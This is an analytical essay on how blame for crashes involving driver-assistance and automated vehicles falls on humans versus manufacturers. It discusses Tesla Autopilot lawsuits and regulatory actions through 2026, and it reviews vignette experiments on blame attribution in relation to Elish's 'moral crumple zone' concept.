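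Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. So in the typical case, a jury could find Tesla one-third responsible and the driver's family would still collect nothing in most states. This is perhaps the clearest legal counterpart to a moral crumple zone in the Tesla record, because the driver's side bears the whole loss even though the jury found the manufacturer partly at fault. However, the rule applies equally to cases that don't involve automation, such as a lawsuit over faulty brakes.

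Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. Afterwards, it asked the court in a 71-page motion to throw out the verdict or hold a new trial, arguing among other things that references to Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict.

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9, 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, led a coalition that urged the court to vacate the verdict and reject any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber's page on the case lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to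 three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026). The effect of that limit depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would substantially reduce the punitive damages, but three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury imposed.

### Whether the verdict counts against Elish's concept

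The verdict counts against a strong version of the concept, in which the technology appears faultless. Tesla's main defence was to blame the driver, McGee. The jury largely accepted that he was at fault, but still found the design defective and punished Tesla.

McGee's larger share of the blame, 67 percent, does not by itself support Elish, because her definition requires that blame be misattributed and control be limited. Two-thirds may be a fair share, since McGee chose to look for his phone and was pressing the accelerator while he did so. His admission of fault suggests that he might have agreed. Elish warns that people may come to accept blame they do not deserve, so the admission can't settle the matter, but the physical evidence also suggests that he was at fault.

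It probably also mattered that the victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, had never agreed to Tesla's warnings and had no control over the car, so Tesla could not argue that they should have paid attention. This fits Stilgoe's suggestion that investigators would have viewed the Williston crash differently if it had killed a bystander. But Riad's victims were also bystanders, and prosecutors pursued only the driver. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, whereas a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge each party and then prove a crime. Whether a case is civil or criminal may therefore affect who bears the blame as much as the automation does.

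### Does Autopilot switch off to shift the blame?

A popular claim holds that Autopilot switches itself off just before a crash so that Tesla can say the human was driving. It has some basis in the regulator's data. In June 2022, NHTSA reported that in 16 crashes where Teslas struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles, Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before impact.

Autopilot switching off just before a crash does not show that Tesla designed it to avoid blame. A driver who brakes or grabs the wheel at the last moment switches it off, and the system may stop steering because it can no longer handle the situation. Autopilot also does not always switch off before a crash, and it was still on when the car in Culver City hit the fire truck.

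Switching off so late would not keep a crash out of the statistics either. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report qualifying crashes if driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Tesla's safety figures include crashes in which Autopilot switched off within five seconds of impact. A company could still tell reporters, accurately but misleadingly, that the system was off when the car crashed. The NHTSA finding is better evidence of the handoff problem, because a driver who gets control back less than a second before impact can do almost nothing to prevent the crash.

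### New crashes, rulings and robotaxis in 2026

After the *Benavides* verdict, Tesla settled several other suits and stopped using the name "Autopilot". In September 2026 it settled another suit, over a death, as Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports. Settlements can compensate families who might get nothing from a jury, but they also prevent a jury from dividing the blame.

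Courts and regulators have disagreed more about the consequences of Tesla's marketing than about whether it was misleading. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive and threatened to suspend the company's sales licence. Tesla avoided a halt to its sales, according to a headline carried with Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In a separate class action, buyers accused the company of making false promises about self-driving. Tesla argued that there was no evidence that all of them had seen the statement at issue, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then broke up the class, as Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports. Such a ruling decides whether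 buyers can sue together without deciding whether the promises were true.

A crash discussed in June 2026 shows how much blame can depend on what the driver did. A Model 3, reportedly with driver assistance engaged, left a residential street in Texas at 73 mph and hit a brick house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing inside. Tesla vice president Ashok Elluswamy wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB later found the same, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

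If that is right, the driver is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because flooring the accelerator is a direct use of control rather than a lapse in monitoring. Marquette Law School notes that, as in the Key Largo crash, the car drove off the road into a large, visible object. Tesla may therefore still have to explain why the car's safety systems did not intervene, but that question concerns limiting the damage from a driver's action.

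Outsiders often cannot make even this distinction. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) drew on partly redacted federal records. A system that was engaged during a crash may not have caused it, and without details of the driver's actions, readers can interpret the same record as supporting either side's account.

When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, employees rode in the front passenger seat as safety monitors. Like Vasquez, they were paid to watch a system their employer had built, but they had no steering wheel in front of them. If a monitor were blamed for a crash, the case would fit Elish's definition better than Vasquez's does, because the monitor would have had much less control.

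On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In October the agency began evaluating a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the allegation as against the automated driving system, since a Cybercab passenger has no accelerator.

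## Experiments and surveys on whom people blame

Comparing the Tempe and Tesla cases cannot show whether automation itself changes whom people blame, because the cases differ in so many other ways. Elish's concept implies that people shift blame from the machine to the nearest human. Researchers have tested this by giving people short written accounts of a crash, known as vignettes, and changing one detail at a time, such as who was driving.

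### When the human and the machine both make a mistake

The best-known experiments began before the Tempe crash. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first one's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. A car with a machine as the main driver and a human as the second resembles a Tesla on Autopilot or Uber's test vehicle.

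In each story a pedestrian died. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. They ran the main experiments with 786 and 779 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

| Who drove and who erred | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine or its maker |
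|---|---|---|
| Human alone, errs | 76 | 36 |
| Machine alone, errs | 33 | 76 |
| Machine drives safely, human wrongly overrides it | 87 | 16 |
| Human drives safely, machine wrongly overrides the human | 19 | 84 |
| Machine drives, human supervises, both err | 73 | 57 |
| Human drives, machine supervises, both err | 78 | 53 |
| Two humans, both err | 74 | |
| Two machines, both err | | 68 |

The figures for cars with a single driver come from the second experiment and the others from the first. When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. This was also true of wrongful overrides, in which the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. When both drivers erred, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the second failing to intervene, people blamed the human more than the machine.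 In the arrangement closest to the Tempe crash, with a machine driving and a human supervising, the difference in blame was about 16 points in the first experiment and 11 in the second.

The human in that arrangement got no more blame than a human driving alone or with another human. The gap arose because people blamed the machine less when it shared the car with a human. The human's presence therefore seemed to protect the machine, as Elish's concept predicts, but participants did not shift the machine's lost share of blame to the human. In the stories, the human also had the same chance to save the pedestrian as the machine, so the results do not show whether people blame someone who had little control.

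In the published version, Awad and Levine (2020) and their co-authors put the average gap at about 17 points in both experiments. They also tested dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. They had reported no reliable gap there in the preprint, but in the published analysis, which left out ratings of the car's programmer, they found one of 3.6 points.

They then rewrote the cases where both drivers err to look like news articles. Among 375 people on Mechanical Turk, the gap was 10.7 points. Two months later, the polling company YouGov gave the same materials to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap was 2.6 points. The change of sample probably explains most of that drop, so the smallest estimate is the best one for the American public.

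Awad and Levine expect juries to be biased towards absolving manufacturers when both the human driver and the automated car make mistakes. Lawsuits would then put too little pressure on companies to improve their cars, and federal safety rules might have to provide that pressure instead. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when manufacturers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people attributed crashes to drivers.

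A gap of 2.6 points only weakly supports this forecast. In the national sample, humans and machines all scored between about 66 and 70, so respondents did not absolve the machine. The *Benavides* jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but it also imposed punitive damages on Tesla.

### Drivers who had little chance to act

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, came closer to Elish's definition by asking how much control the driver had. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online. In their vignettes, a partially automated car drove well for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and prompted the driver to take over immediately. The driver did not, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been attentive, had chosen a distraction such as looking for a podcast, or had begun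 to daydream.

Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but this had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. Using a statistical model that adjusted for other factors, the researchers estimated that participants rated the driver's responsibility 65 points above the car's and 56 above the manufacturer's on a 100-point scale. Participants blamed daydreaming drivers about as much as those who had chosen their distraction.

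The paper's full title describes the crashes as ones the drivers could not reasonably avoid, but the vignettes did not state this. They also made the driver less able to avoid the crash through inattention, which many people would consider the fault itself. Few would excuse a drunk driver for having slow reactions. The daydreaming versions are a better test because people do not choose to let their minds wander, and in those versions participants still put the blame on the driver.

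Participants often explained that the driver had chosen to use such a car and was supposed to supervise it. Most had rarely or never driven one, and the researchers did not tell them how badly people monitor automation. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, blamed the driver less. It is unclear whether explaining automation complacency to everyone would have had the same effect.

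Some people assign responsibility even to those with no control. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable*, found that participants in China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than taxi passengers. Participants expected the occupants to foresee what might happen if they used such a car, though they did not think the occupants had more control than taxi passengers.

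### A safety driver modelled on Vasquez

Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier (2021), in *Plenty of blame to go around*, based their vignette on the Tempe crash. In it, "Kate", an experienced test driver for a car company, is looking at her phone when her vehicle kills a pedestrian crossing illegally. They ran two experiments, with 310 and 260 people from Mechanical Turk, in the spring of 2020, before prosecutors had charged Vasquez. Participants rated the responsibility of Kate, the company and the pedestrian from 0 to 100, and said whether Kate and the company's chief executive should be held criminally responsible.

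The version closest to Tempe stated that the car needed constant human supervision:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's responsibility | 74 | 60 |
| Company's responsibility | 52 | 59 |
| Would hold the driver criminally responsible | 56% | 58% |
| Would hold the chief executive criminally responsible | 33% | 55% |

In the first experiment Kate clearly received the most blame, but in the second she and the company received equal blame. The researchers had changed the wording and the starting position of the rating slider between the two, but could not say why the results differed.

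Both experiments also included a version in which Kate had turned self-driving mode off. Participants rated her about as responsible as when she was supervising, while the company's rating fell to 40 in the first experiment and 34 in the second. Automation therefore increased the responsibility participants assigned to the company but did not reliably reduce the driver's.

Copp and colleagues describe a "stark asymmetry" against humans. Overall, participants blamed the driver, Kate, more than the company, with average scores of 68 against 54 in the first experiment and 60 against 52 in the second. But these averages include the version in which Kate was driving without automation, where people naturally blamed her more. In the second experiment, blame for the driver and the company did not reliably differ in any version with the automation on.

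Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, studied public comments on the Uber case and then ran an experiment. In both, people held the test driver more responsible than the manufacturer, but held the manufacturer partly responsible too. Some commenters thought anyone watching an automated system would inevitably become bored and inattentive, while others thought the driver could have stayed alert. Varying this point in the experiment made no significant difference to the ratings.

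The experiment also included an ordinary driver, whom participants held only as responsible as the manufacturer. The NTSB similarly emphasized the technology more in its findings on the Tesla crashes than in those on the Tempe crash. People may expect more of someone whose job is to watch the road.

Public comments show what some readers thought, but they cannot confirm Elish's account of the news coverage, which she based on selected headlines. To test it, researchers would have to take a full sample of articles and count how many focused on the car and how many on the safety driver each day.

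### Crashes for which people judge the machine more harshly

Other experiments have found a bias against machines. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), a team led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University in China asked people to judge crashes of semi-automated cars caused by either the automation or the human. Participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more for crashes the automation caused than they blamed the human for crashes the human caused. When the automation was the cause, they also wanted more compensation for the victim and considered the crash more severe, whether it had injured or killed someone. The researchers call this "blame attribution asymmetry" and suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings.

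In Britain, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared blame for a human driving alone with blame for a machine driving alone in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021). They ran one experiment with 198 people and another with 317, in which each person read about either the human or the machine making the same mistakes. Participants blamed the machine more, though the researchers concede that the differences "may seem small". The difficulty of the situation affected blame far more. In the second experiment, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones.

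These participants thought the machine more likely to make a mistake, which counts against the idea that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. Awad's American experiment found no difference between a human and a machine driving alone, with both at 76. The bias against machines may therefore be weak, or depend on the story and on who reads it.

Judges were the most directly relevant participants. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) surveyed 967 of them, nearly all trial judges, in the United States and Canada. In the first study's scenario, glare from a mirrored building led a taxi to hit a jaywalker who was glancing at her phone. Some judges read that a human was driving. The others read that the taxi was fully driverless and that such cars have accident rates similar to those of human drivers.

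The judges put 52 percent of the fault on the taxi when it was driverless and 43 percent when a human drove it, with the rest going to the pedestrian in each case. The human driver's name seemed to matter too. "Brad" received 39 percent, "DeShawn" 43 and "Bonnie" 47, and Bonnie's share was not significantly different from the driverless taxi's.

In a second study, the judges set damages for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 against the driverless taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one, but the median was $100,000 for both. The averages differed because of awards at the extremes, in particular because fewer judges awarded nothing when the taxi was driverless.

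### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict arises because the experiments compared different things. Awad and colleagues asked people to judge a human and a machine that had both contributed to the same crash. The British participants and the judges each evaluated one driver, either a human or a machine, and the researchers compared the two groups' answers. A person can, without contradiction, blame a driverless taxi more than a taxi driver for the same mistake and blame an inattentive supervisor more than the car being supervised. Liu's experiments did involve shared control, but they compared crashes caused by either the human or the machine, not crashes in which both failed.

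Sharing a car with a machine may itself affect how much people blame the human. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied humans and machines that acted independently in driving, medicine and the military. In the first two of their three studies, people blamed whoever had broken a norm, with no difference between humans and machines. This finding is hard to reconcile with a general readiness to blame the human.

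The driver's role affects blame more consistently than the driver's practical ability to act. When Copp's vignette said that the car did not need supervision, participants rated Kate 13 points less responsible in the first experiment and 11 points less in the second. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, likewise found that people held the human less responsible as automation increased, partly because the human seemed to have less control. Yet Beckers's participants made no allowance for a supervisor's lapsed attention. People may adjust for the control that a role officially gives someone but overlook how the role wears down attention. If so, they are especially likely to misjudge the handoff problem, on which much of Elish's argument depends.

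The answer options given to participants do not explain the conflicting findings well. In the main studies of shared control, participants could blame the car or its maker, and in Beckers's experiment they gave the car and its maker similar ratings. People can also hold an automated system responsible when it only assists the driver. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people rated an AI driving assistant 143 points less responsible for a crash than the human when the assistant was inactive, but only 68 points less when it was active, on a scale of more than 100 points.

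How people are asked to assign blame probably matters more. When they rate each party on a separate scale, they can hold everyone responsible, and Copp's participants gave even the pedestrian more than 50 points on average. Under comparative fault, jurors divide the blame among the parties, so assigning more to the company means assigning less to someone else.

### From vignettes to prosecutors and jurors

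The judges' study comes closest to a real decision, because it used real judges and made them divide the fault. Even a modest bias can decide such a case, because in the states surveyed the pedestrian could recover damages only if the judge put at least half the fault on the taxi. When the taxi was driverless, 67 percent of judges did so, compared with 51 percent when a human was driving. But nobody was supervising the driverless taxi, so the result cannot be applied directly to a safety driver or a Tesla owner.

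Vignettes also present as fact things that the parties to a lawsuit would dispute, and they leave out much of the evidence. Copp's participants did not learn that a company had disabled the car's own emergency braking or removed a second employee, and they might have blamed the company more if they had. They also did not see a video of the driver looking down, which might have led them to blame the company less. Jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions on the law and argue with one another before they decide. Awad and Levine acknowledge that emotional details and other people's opinions could change reactions to a real crash.

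Reading about a crash is also different from being in one. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving simulator experiment in which another car clearly caused the collision. People who had been driving manually blamed the other car, but those who had been using the automation blamed the automation.

The experiments are least informative about prosecutors, who must decide what they can prove and against whom. Between a third and just over half of Copp's participants would have held the chief executive criminally responsible even when the company required supervision, although the vignette described nothing the executive had done. Participants faced no consequences for giving that answer, so these figures may overstate support for a real prosecution. Even so, they make it doubtful that public indifference to the company's role explains why only Vasquez faced charges.
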